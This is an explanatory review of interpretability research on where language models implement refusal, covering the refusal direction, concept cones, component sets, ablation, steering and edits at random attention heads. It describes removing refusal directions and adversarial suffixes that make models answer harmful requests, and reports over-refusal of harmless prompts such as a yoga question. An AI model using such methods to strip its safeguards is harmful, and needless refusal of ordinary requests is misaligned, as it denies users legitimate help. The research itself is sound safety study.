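# Where a language model enforces its rules: what interpretability can and cannot locate

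## What it means for a rule to have a place inside a model

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline some requests and to follow other rules about what they write. Refusal means declining a request, and safety behaviour means the wider set of trained rules that includes refusal. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside neural networks, have tried to find the parts of the model that produce this behaviour. A localization claim is a claim that a specific part of the model is responsible for a behaviour.

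Where a rule is located matters in practice because companies often train a finished model further for a new task, which can weaken its refusals. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that stay fixed unless the model is trained again. If refusal depended on a small set of these weights, developers could freeze that set during the later training. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) give this as a central motive for looking for such a set. If refusal comes from many parts of the model at once, freezing one set may protect very little.

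### One request on its way through the model

Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer. When a user types "Write a threatening letter to my neighbour", the model splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In Alpaca-7B, the open model that Wang and Veitch (2025) examined in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, each vector holds 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through Alpaca's 32 layers, each of which adds something to them. The running total at each token is called the residual stream. All the numbers a model computes while processing a text are its activations, which change with every text while the weights stay fixed.

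A layer makes two additions to the stream. One comes from its attention heads, units that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head assigns a share of its attention to every token so far, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens in proportion to the shares. A head at the end of the request might in this way carry forward something from the word "threatening". The other addition comes from a feed-forward block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. Each MLP neuron, one hidden unit in this block, computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and, when the result makes it active, adds a fixed vector of its own. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

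h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the stream once the attention heads have made their addition. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. Because every part adds to the same stream, the final vector is the starting vector plus all the contributions made along the way, and a researcher can take out one contribution and let the rest of the model run.

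After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the most probable token is "I", as the opening of "I can't help with that", the model adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A refusal is therefore a series of ordinary next-token predictions, and no stage of the architecture compares the request with a list of rules.

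### How the model comes to refuse

No programmer wrote such a stage either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers design the training process, but the network learns its own mechanisms, which the developers in almost all cases do not understand. A base model first learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers, some of them refusals. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models refuse some harmful instructions even before post-training.

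*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three ways of training the same base models to refuse. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, complied with 65.5% of 420 harmful prompts. Plain fine-tuning on sample answers lowered the rate to 34.3%, fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning to 6.7%, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers to 1.2%. The component with the largest effect on refusal also changed. After plain fine-tuning it was an attention head in layer 30, which worked against refusing. After training with reasoning it was the MLP in layer 31, and after training on pairs the effect was spread over many MLPs. The training on pairs used a differently composed dataset, so the comparison between the other two methods is cleaner. Even so, a location found in one model may reflect how that model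 was trained and need not hold for language models in general.

### Reading, changing and using

A researcher who reports that refusal is located in layer 14 may mean that she can read from the activations there whether a request is harmful, that she can change the model's answer by altering them, or that the model itself relies on layer 14 when it refuses. Studies often conflate these claims. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns against this with the formula "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

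The usual tool for reading is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. The researcher collects activations for several hundred harmful and harmless requests and fits the classifier to tell them apart. The property often varies along a single line in the space of activations, which researchers call a direction. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A model needs to register that a letter is meant to threaten whether it writes the letter or declines.

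Researchers can try to change a model's behaviour at a particular place by editing the weights or steering the activations there. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream, h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction associated with refusal and α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards refusing and a negative one towards complying. If steering works, the output is sensitive to a change at that point, but the model may never produce that change on its own. Wang and Veitch also found that edits at randomly chosen heads could work as well as edits at the heads a probe had picked out. Conversely, a choice can be clearly located and still be hard to steer. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) applied one procedure to sign errors in mathematics, with five models and two tasks. The procedure located the choice of sign clearly in all ten combinations, but the success of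 steering there ranged from 4% to 93% and was lowest in the combination where the choice was located most clearly.

Testing a claim about use requires a different kind of experiment, in which the researcher interferes with the part while the model runs. In ablation, she removes the part or sets its activations to zero and observes what the model fails to do. Activation interchange, also called activation patching, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. To study refusal, the researcher would take two requests that differ in one respect, such as one for a threatening letter to the neighbour and one for a friendly letter. She runs the model on the friendly request and saves the activations of one head. She then runs it on the threatening request, overwrites that head's activations with the saved ones, and checks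 whether the model still refuses. Both requests are in English and ask for a letter, so a change in the answer points to parts that deal with the threat. Zeroing the head would have deleted everything it carried and pushed the model further from its normal range of activity.

Even good evidence that a model uses a part may not show what the part contributes. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied sums with clock times in the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Ablating five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 for other kinds of question. Restoring the leading head's normal activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, and a probe could read the kind of question from selected heads. However, the leading head was passing on general context rather than the instruction to add.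 Moving its activations from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but activations from another subtraction prompt raised it more, by 1.338. The full test covered about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry an operation from one prompt to another.

### Necessary and sufficient

Ablation and interchange can separately test whether a part is necessary for refusal, meaning that refusals disappear without it, and whether it is sufficient, meaning that it can produce refusals with the rest of the model neutralized. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. The necessity score is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate without the part to the original rate. The sufficiency score is the refusal rate with only that part working normally, divided by the original rate. The following invented figures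 describe two models that each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests and contain two parts, A and B.

| Intervention | Refusals in model 1 | Refusals in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Remove A | 18 | 81 |
| Remove B | 18 | 81 |
| Remove A and B | 9 | 9 |
| Keep only A working | 9 | 72 |

In model 1, part A has a necessity score of 1 − 18/90 = 0.80 and a sufficiency score of 9/90 = 0.10. The model refuses reliably only when A and B are both working. In model 2 the scores for A are reversed, 0.10 and 0.80, because either part alone can produce a refusal. A researcher who removed one part at a time from model 2 would conclude that neither matters much, although removing both eliminates nine refusals in ten. Heimersheim and Nanda use the same contrast, between an AND gate and an OR gate, to show that neither necessity nor sufficiency implies the other.

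Arrangements like model 2 occur in real networks. When researchers ablated the attention heads that a small model uses to complete a sentence with the right name, other heads partly compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which they made up for about 0.7 of the original effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed progressively more of the main heads in GPT-2 small and found that the backup heads responded more strongly with each removal, while randomly chosen heads showed no change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes the idea that backup heads become active only when the main heads are removed, and reports that they already counteract the main heads in the intact model. On either account, a single ablation can understate what a part does. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of parts that researchers identify typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation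 in a behaviour, and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

### Four tests for a located function

Much of the work on refusal looks for a safety region, a subset of parameters, neurons or layers said to carry safety behaviour. Li and colleagues argue that a region should meet at least three criteria before anyone relies on it. One of these, reliability, requires that ablating the region, scaling it up or down, or freezing it during harmful fine-tuning changes the model's answers to safety-related questions. In model 1 above, part A easily meets this criterion.

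Locality requires that the same changes leave other abilities intact. Barez and colleagues offer a related measure, specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on all the behaviours tested. If removing A cuts refusals by 72 points and arithmetic accuracy by 8, its specificity is 72/80, or 0.90. The score depends heavily on which other behaviours the researcher tests. Locality is also hard to achieve for refusal because a model has to interpret a request before it can detect harm in it, and some of the same parts will do both. If networks store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them, as the superposition hypothesis holds, locality would be harder still.

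Convergent identifiability requires that different sets of harmful prompts lead a researcher to the same region of the model. If prompts about violence pick out one group of neurons and prompts about fraud pick out another, the method has found neurons tied to those topics rather than a general place for refusing. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had checked reliability and locality to some extent but had not verified this property. When they compared ten datasets, the overlap between the resulting regions was only low to moderate.

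A region could meet all three criteria and still be one of several routes to the same behaviour. A fourth test, completeness, therefore measures how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can produce. In model 1, 18 of the 90 refusals still occur without A, so a developer who guarded only A would leave whatever produces them unguarded. Li and colleagues raise a similar possibility, which they did not test, that if a region is frozen, other neurons may become active and do similar work.

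A part that passed all four tests would be close to a module, which is a part that performs one function, is little needed for others, and can be changed without disturbing them. A trained network may not divide into modules along the lines of its architecture. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, attention heads or layers, so a failed test may mean only that the researcher chose the wrong unit.

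### Why refusal is only a proxy

Most localization studies measure refusal, usually in open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Refusals are easy to count, sometimes by searching answers for stock phrases. But a model that refuses more is not necessarily safer. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, plain fine-tuning raised a Llama model's refusal rate from 6.0% to 59.6% on harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones.

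A model can also do harm while its refusals work as trained. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., OpenAI, 2025) describes two requests for the same hazardous technical details. OpenAI's o3 model, trained to refuse, declined the request whose wording suggested bad intent and answered the neutral one in full. For GPT-5, OpenAI therefore switched to training based on the content of the answer. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, its reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing however useful it is. Much of such a model's safety behaviour consists of leaving details out of its answers, which a count of refusals would miss.

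Refusal also covers several behaviours. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared refusals due to lack of knowledge with refusals for safety, and found a shared commitment to decline that then takes a different form for each type. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing to give harmful assistance from refusing to engage with users who disclose suicidal thoughts. These users are typically expressing distress, not asking for help with self-harm, but a phrase-matching test may score both refusals alike.

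## The refusal direction and how many directions there are

The best-known localization claim about refusal is that it depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found one direction in each model. Removing it from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies have reproduced both effects in other models, but several dispute that refusal depends on only one direction.

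### One direction in 13 models

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They ran a model on each one and saved the residual stream at the last few tokens before the answer. These tokens belong to the chat template, the fixed text that separates the user's turn from the model's, and by that point the model has processed the whole request. For each layer l and token position i, the researchers subtracted one average from the other:

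r(i, l) = μ_harmful(i, l) − μ_harmless(i, l)

This method is called difference in means. Averaging cancels much of what varies from one request to the next and keeps whatever separates the two groups, including any difference unrelated to harm. The method yields one candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. The researchers used 32 further instructions of each kind to look for a candidate that suppressed refusal when removed, induced it when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour as little as possible.

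The removal step is a form of ablation:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x)

Here r̂ is the chosen vector r scaled to length 1, and r̂ · x measures how far the activation x extends along it. The subtraction sets that amount to zero and leaves the part of x at right angles to r̂ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token. When they added r instead, they did so at every token but only at the layer it came from.

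They tested removing the direction on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and adding it on 100 harmless requests. They scored the answers by searching for stock refusal phrases and by having a separate model judge whether the content was safe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and typically answered the harmless ones. Removing the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers, while adding it made them refuse ordinary questions. For example, when asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

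Removing the refusal direction did little damage to other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell consistently across models, and Llama-3 70B's dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Some TruthfulQA questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, topics a model might also refuse to discuss.

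It is harder to establish that the refusal direction fully accounts for refusal, because the Llama-2 models could still avoid giving harmful answers after it was removed. On another set of 159 harmful requests, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time after the removal when it had no system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines, it did so 22.6% of the time. For Llama-2 70B the two figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, showed little difference. Further tests suggested that the wording of the prompts does not fully explain why Llama-2 and Qwen differed.

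One experiment bears on whether a model uses the direction when nobody edits its activations. Arditi and colleagues took a string of text that stops Qwen 1.8B from refusing and appended it to harmful requests. The activations' component along the direction fell to about the level seen for harmless requests, but it stayed high when they appended a random string of the same length. The eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the appended string. The experiment covered only one model and one string. The researchers describe the study as closer to an "existence proof" than to a careful account of how best to find the direction. They also leave open whether the direction represents refusal or something else, such as harm or danger, a distinction later studies examine.

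### What kind of place a direction is

A direction specifies a weighted combination of all the numbers in an activation, and every layer can raise or lower it, so it isn't a part of the model the way an attention head is. Finding the refusal direction locates refusal in the space of activations but doesn't identify which layers and components put it there. Removing the direction permanently would mean altering every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. A developer who wanted to protect refusal by freezing a few weights would learn little from the direction about which ones to freeze.

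The chosen vector comes from one layer, and a 2026 replication in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested whether that layer has a special role. The most effective vector came from layer 12. Removing it throughout the model stopped 97 of 100 refusals, counted by matching stock refusal phrases. Removing each layer's own difference-in-means vector from that layer also stopped 97, and doing the same at every layer except 12 stopped 98.

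Researchers can therefore remove refusal without intervening at layer 12. The experiment spared only that layer, so it does not show that the same is true of every other layer. It also does not show that layer 12 contributes nothing to refusal, because an intervention at layer 13 removes whatever layer 12 has just added to the residual stream. The test does show that researchers can find and remove the signal at more than one layer. A report that refusal is "in layer 12" may only identify the layer where one vector was easiest to extract.

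### Two harms and their average

Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four datasets covering many kinds of harm, so their vector is an average over all of them. Such an average can hide separate checks for different harms. Suppose, as an invented example, that each activation has two numbers, and that requests about weapons shift it by (2, 0) while requests about fraud shift it by (0, 2). The model refuses whenever either number exceeds 1.5. It therefore has two separate checks, and the two shifts are at right angles, but difference in means over equal numbers of each request returns only their average, (1, 1).

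| Intervention | Weapons request | Fraud request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0), refuses | (0, 2), refuses | (0, 0), answers |
| Remove the weapons direction | (0, 0), answers | (0, 2), refuses | (0, 0), answers |
| Remove the average direction | (1, −1), answers | (−1, 1), answers | (0, 0), answers |
| Add the average at double strength | (4, 2), refuses | (2, 4), refuses | (2, 2), refuses |

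The average direction passes both tests from the 2024 study. Removing it ends all refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse a harmless request. But the model never computes (1, 1) for any single kind of harm, so finding one effective direction does not prove that a single mechanism produces refusals.

Real models may contain something similar. *Refusal Is Complicated As Hell*, an informal research update on models of about 9 billion parameters, reports two almost orthogonal directions that control refusal for two categories of harm. The researchers say they cannot yet show that the two directions have different causes.

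In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison, computing a direction for each of 11 categories of request in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concerned safety, such as hate speech and assistance with crime. Others covered requests that exceed the model's abilities, treat it as a human being or leave out necessary information, and one consisted of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, it was typically 0.4 to 0.6, though some pairs were close to 0. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest.

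Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 100 prompts that call for refusal and 100 that do not, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. With any of the directions added, Gemma refused 92 to 100% of the first group and 93 to 100% of the second. These rates are too close to the maximum to distinguish the directions well, but Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off with weaker steering. The directions for categories unrelated to safety took effect more gradually, and in Qwen 7B the direction for incomplete requests barely changed the refusal rates. The directions differed more clearly in the wording they produced. The one for humanizing requests led the model to stress that it is not human, and the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

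Removing directions separated the categories much more sharply. In Gemma, removing the direction for a single category turned at most 14.1% of refusals into answers, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 81.1%. In Llama 3 8B, a single category's direction turned at most 39.1%, and the mixture turned 69.5%. Qwen was less uniform, since one category's direction alone turned 73.5%, compared with 87.1% for the mixture. The paper also describes removing the safety direction as nearly eliminating refusals across the safety categories, which is hard to reconcile with its overall figures of 1.8 to 14.1%.

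The example above shows that an average can work even when the two shifts have nothing in common, so the success of the mixed direction does not establish Joad and colleagues' conclusion that the categories share a substantial component. The cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 are also weaker evidence of sharing than they appear, because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting the average for the same set of harmless prompts, which makes them point partly the same way. Even if the category averages and the harmless average were unrelated vectors of equal length, the resulting directions would have a cosine of 0.5.

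Better evidence for a shared component comes from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, which used separate controls for each kind of refusal. Its dataset has 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. One prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, so the model should say it does not know. Another asks about a real but sensitive target. The other two are controls, each changing as few words as possible to make one of these requests answerable. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal reached a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

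The same study measures how far each direction extends along the line midway between them, and finds values of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1. The proper comparison is 0.71, the value for two directions at right angles, such as the weapons and fraud shifts above. A transfer test is more informative, and shows that the overlap is uneven. Probes trained to recognize safety refusals correctly classified 80 to 86% of the prompts about missing knowledge, but probes trained on missing knowledge were only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts. Guessing would give 50%.

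Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the overlap consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. These vectors, called features, are often easier to interpret than individual neurons. For every category, they selected the ten features that were active much more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A few features recurred across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. The recurring features included some for harmful requests and prohibited content, and the others included some for legal disclaimers and for kinds of input the model cannot handle. Steering with the selected features increased refusals far more than steering with random ones.

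A language model wrote the descriptions of these features, and it described several of the shared ones as concerning harm in one dataset and the model's abilities in another. The core may therefore be less uniform than the word suggests. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features, and adding any of them at sufficient strength activates enough of the shared features to produce a refusal.

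### Cones of directions

Difference in means gives only one vector for each layer and position, so it cannot show whether other directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by gradient descent, the step-by-step optimization also used to train neural networks. They started from a random vector and adjusted it so that removing it would end refusals of harmful requests but leave answers to harmless requests unchanged, and adding it would cause refusals of harmless requests. Removing the optimized vectors had fewer side effects than removing the averaged ones. On TruthfulQA, Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 unmodified, 47.8 with the averaged direction removed and 51.4 with the optimized one removed. Some of the damage from removing the averaged direction was therefore due to the choice of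 vector rather than to the removal of refusal itself.

The researchers then looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone is built from N vectors at right angles to one another, b₁ to b_N, and contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

In two dimensions, a cone is a wedge, such as the quarter of the plane between two axes. Every direction inside a concept cone should control refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 directions at random from each cone and removed them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and this happened sooner in the smaller Qwen models. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions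 levelled off at four.

Orthogonal directions can still depend on each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found an effective direction orthogonal to the averaged one and removed each in turn. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, because the nonlinear steps between layers mix directions that were separate before. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if removing either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at every layer.

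A search under this condition still found several directions that suppressed refusal far better than random vectors, although each new one was weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once ended more refusals, and removing four together ended more than removing the averaged direction alone. Removing several averaged directions from different layers brought no such gain. This is the best evidence in the study that the model has more than one mechanism for refusing.

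The main objection is that an optimizer may find directions that change the answer but play no part in ordinary refusals. To address it, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would suppress the first of the independent directions. With the suffixes they found, the model gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests. Input text can therefore suppress the direction, but text designed to do so is weak evidence about what happens with typical requests. All the searches for directions also used the same sample answers as targets, which the researchers had generated with the help of the averaged direction. More varied targets might reveal mechanisms that these searches missed.

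Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many dimensions are needed for reliable control. They define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the number of directions at which adding and removing them stops becoming more effective. For safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, that number was one. Three ways of computing a single direction gave distinct results, but all three worked in Qwen and two worked in Llama. This is compatible with the cones, where any one of many different directions is enough.

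When Wang and colleagues told the models to decline every request, including harmless ones, however, removing the safety direction hardly affected the refusals. They then computed up to five directions from pairs of refusing and affirmative answers, but removing all five had little effect in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. They infer that refusal has a more complex structure in such cases. But they computed the safety directions from requests and the other directions from complete answers, and this difference may explain part of the failure.

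Straight lines may also be too simple a description of refusal. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) projected the activations of six small models into two dimensions by several methods. The separation between harmful and harmless requests scored −0.40 to −0.51 with a linear method and −0.65 to −0.89 with a nonlinear one, on a scale from 0 (no separation) to −1 (very strong separation). The nonlinear method is designed to bring out clusters, and the researchers did not test whether the models use the curved structure it shows.

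### Which components write the direction

In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) traced the refusal direction to the components that contribute it to the residual stream. A component here is the complete attention output or the complete MLP of one layer, which is coarser than a single head or neuron. In four models, they took every component before the layer with the most effective direction and removed the direction from each component's output before it joined the stream. They then dropped components from this intervention one by one as long as the effect on refusal remained.

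| Model | Components in the chosen set | Effect compared with removal from the stream | Effect when only the other components are changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 of 27 (48%) | 88.3% | 1.6% |
| Phi-4 Mini | 11 of 29 (38%) | 96.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 11 of 39 (28%) | 90.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24B | 10 of 35 (29%) | 100.5% | 17.8% |

Between 28 and 48% of the components retain 88 to 101% of the effect. Siu and colleagues call these sets sufficient, meaning that intervening on them is enough to suppress refusal. This is closer to what the previous section called joint necessity, since the model largely stops refusing once the whole set no longer writes the direction. The last column shows whether the set can sustain refusal alone. In Gemma and Phi-4 it nearly can, since silencing all the other components along this direction changes almost nothing. In Qwen3 and Mistral,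 the other components also matter.

Attention made the largest individual contributions in all four models, and it distinguished harmful from harmless requests more clearly than the MLPs did. Many MLPs pushed the residual stream towards refusal for both kinds of request, and two in Qwen3 pushed against it. The selected sets of components account for only 50 to 63% of the refusal direction. The rest comes from many components whose contributions were too small for them to be selected.

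Restricting the intervention also reduced its side effects in Phi-4 Mini. Removing the direction from every earlier component lowered the model's scores by 22.4 points on MMLU and 28.1 on school mathematics. Removing only about half of the direction's coordinates, and only from the chosen set of components, reduced the losses to 2.0 and 1.4 points. In this model, the direction evidently overlaps with information needed for other tasks. The other three models' scores fell little under either version.

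The refusal direction is barely more concentrated in a subset of its coordinates than a random vector, though Siu and colleagues treat this concentration as a second kind of sparsity. They kept the 51 to 54% of coordinates that make up 95% of the direction's squared length, and preserved 86 to 99% of the effect. A random vector with normally distributed coordinates would need about 55% of them to reach the same 95%. The finding about components does not depend on this second kind of sparsity.

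The chosen sets are not unique. When the researchers began discarding components, many choices were tied, and in the first round it made almost no difference which one they kept. They repeated the procedure with random tie-breaking and compared four of the resulting sets for each model. Between 8 and 12 components appeared in all four sets, and another 3 to 9 appeared in only some. The sets suppressed refusal about equally well, to within 2.8 percentage points. Given Wang and Veitch's result with random heads, a comparison with random sets of the same size would test the selection more directly.

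## What a successful edit proves: truthfulness edited at random attention heads

To support a localization claim, researchers often change the activations in one part of a model and take the resulting change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour depends on that part. Wang and Veitch tested this inference on truthfulness, which is easier to score in detail than refusal. Edits at 16 attention heads picked by probes made their model's answers more truthful, but so did well-made edits at heads picked at random.

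### Sixteen heads chosen by probes

Wang and Veitch repeated an earlier experiment called inference-time intervention on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with an average of 3.2 truthful and 4.1 false answers each. They ran the model on questions followed by a truthful or a false answer, saved the 128 numbers that each head produced at the last token, and trained one probe per head to distinguish truthful answers from false ones. They took the 16 heads with the most accurate probes as the candidate location.

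For each chosen head, the researchers used the same activations to compute the difference in means between truthful and false answers. They scaled this difference and added it to the head's output at every token as the model generated its answer. A judge model scored the answers for both truthfulness and informativeness, because declining to comment avoids falsehoods without giving any information. The main measure was the product of the two scores.

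They then did the same with 16 randomly drawn heads and repeated the draw 16 times. Editing the chosen heads produced significantly higher scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

The probes and the edits relied on the same statistics. Where a probe performs badly, the difference between the two averages may be mostly noise, so editing the random heads may have failed only because the method produced poor edits for them.

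### The best edit a location allows

To make the comparison fair, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location. They arranged the data into 6,560 training pairs, each with a question x, a truthful answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, and used a training method for such preference pairs called IPO. It minimizes

[ log( (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) / (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where π is the probability under the edited model and π₀ the probability under the original. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds from the false answer towards the truthful one. The target 1/(2τ) limits the shift, which helps to keep the rest of the model's behaviour intact.

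The edit itself had the form

r′ = r + (a · o) W b

Here r is the residual stream after a layer's attention heads have added to it, o is the output of all those heads joined into one vector, and W is the matrix that carries this output into the stream. The edit adds the vector b to the heads' output, scaled by a · o, which depends on the current text. Training adjusts a and b. To confine an edit to certain heads, the researchers kept the entries of b for all other heads at zero.

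When the method edited all the heads, the model's answers were almost always both truthful and informative. Wang and Veitch treat this as the result of fine-tuning the whole model, although the method changes only the attention output matrices. Optimized edits at the 16 chosen heads did about as well, but optimized edits at the same random heads that had looked useless before were often just as good. Without that comparison, the result at the chosen heads would look like excellent evidence for the location.

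Editing 16 heads at once might give an optimizer too much freedom, so the researchers also edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched full fine-tuning, though none of the probes on those five heads was accurate. If that sample is typical, editing any one of around 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would work as well. The other 19 edits fell short, so heads are not interchangeable, but no single head can be the sole location of truthfulness in Alpaca.

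These edits are only partly local, because b is confined to the chosen head but a reads the output of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit at one random head can therefore use information about truthfulness from other heads in the layer. Restricting a to the chosen head as well would make the search a stricter test and might show clearer differences between heads.

The heads picked by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. These heads may matter more for how the model ranks answers it is given than for what it writes, though Wang and Veitch do not consider the result rigorous evidence of this.

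### Facts edited where they are not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, had already found a similar gap for facts. They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce, and located each one by causal tracing, a form of activation interchange. They first added noise to the subject of each sentence. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the probability returned.

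Next they edited the weights of one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer, and compared how well the edit worked with the tracing result for the same layer. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13). Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

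The method scored above 96% on average at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for other tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those cases, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. They conclude that tracing and editing are ways to answer different questions, not that tracing is wrong.

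Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, challenge the same assumption for unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a trained model. Such disputes are hard to settle because there is no independent way to check where a trained model stores a fact. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed in which researchers choose where the knowledge will be stored before training the model on the data.

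### A route made by the edit

An optimized edit can change behaviour through a path that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

For an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. For an input of 3, they hold (3, 0, 3) and the output is 3. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and interchanges only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the run on 3. The units then hold (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. Replacing h₃ alone would give the same answer. But in normal use h₂ is always zero and h₁ doesn't affect the output, so the edit produced the expected result through a dormant unit, h₂.

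Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how far optimization inflates such effects in real models. At each place, they compared the effect of swapping a learned direction with the effect of swapping the entire state. Swapping the entire state requires no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there. In six small models, the learned direction had the larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At one verb in a film review, swapping the entire state moved the model's verdict 9% of the way to the opposite answer, while swapping only the learned part moved it 86%. Most of the difference came from later attention heads giving the verb more weight than they otherwise would.

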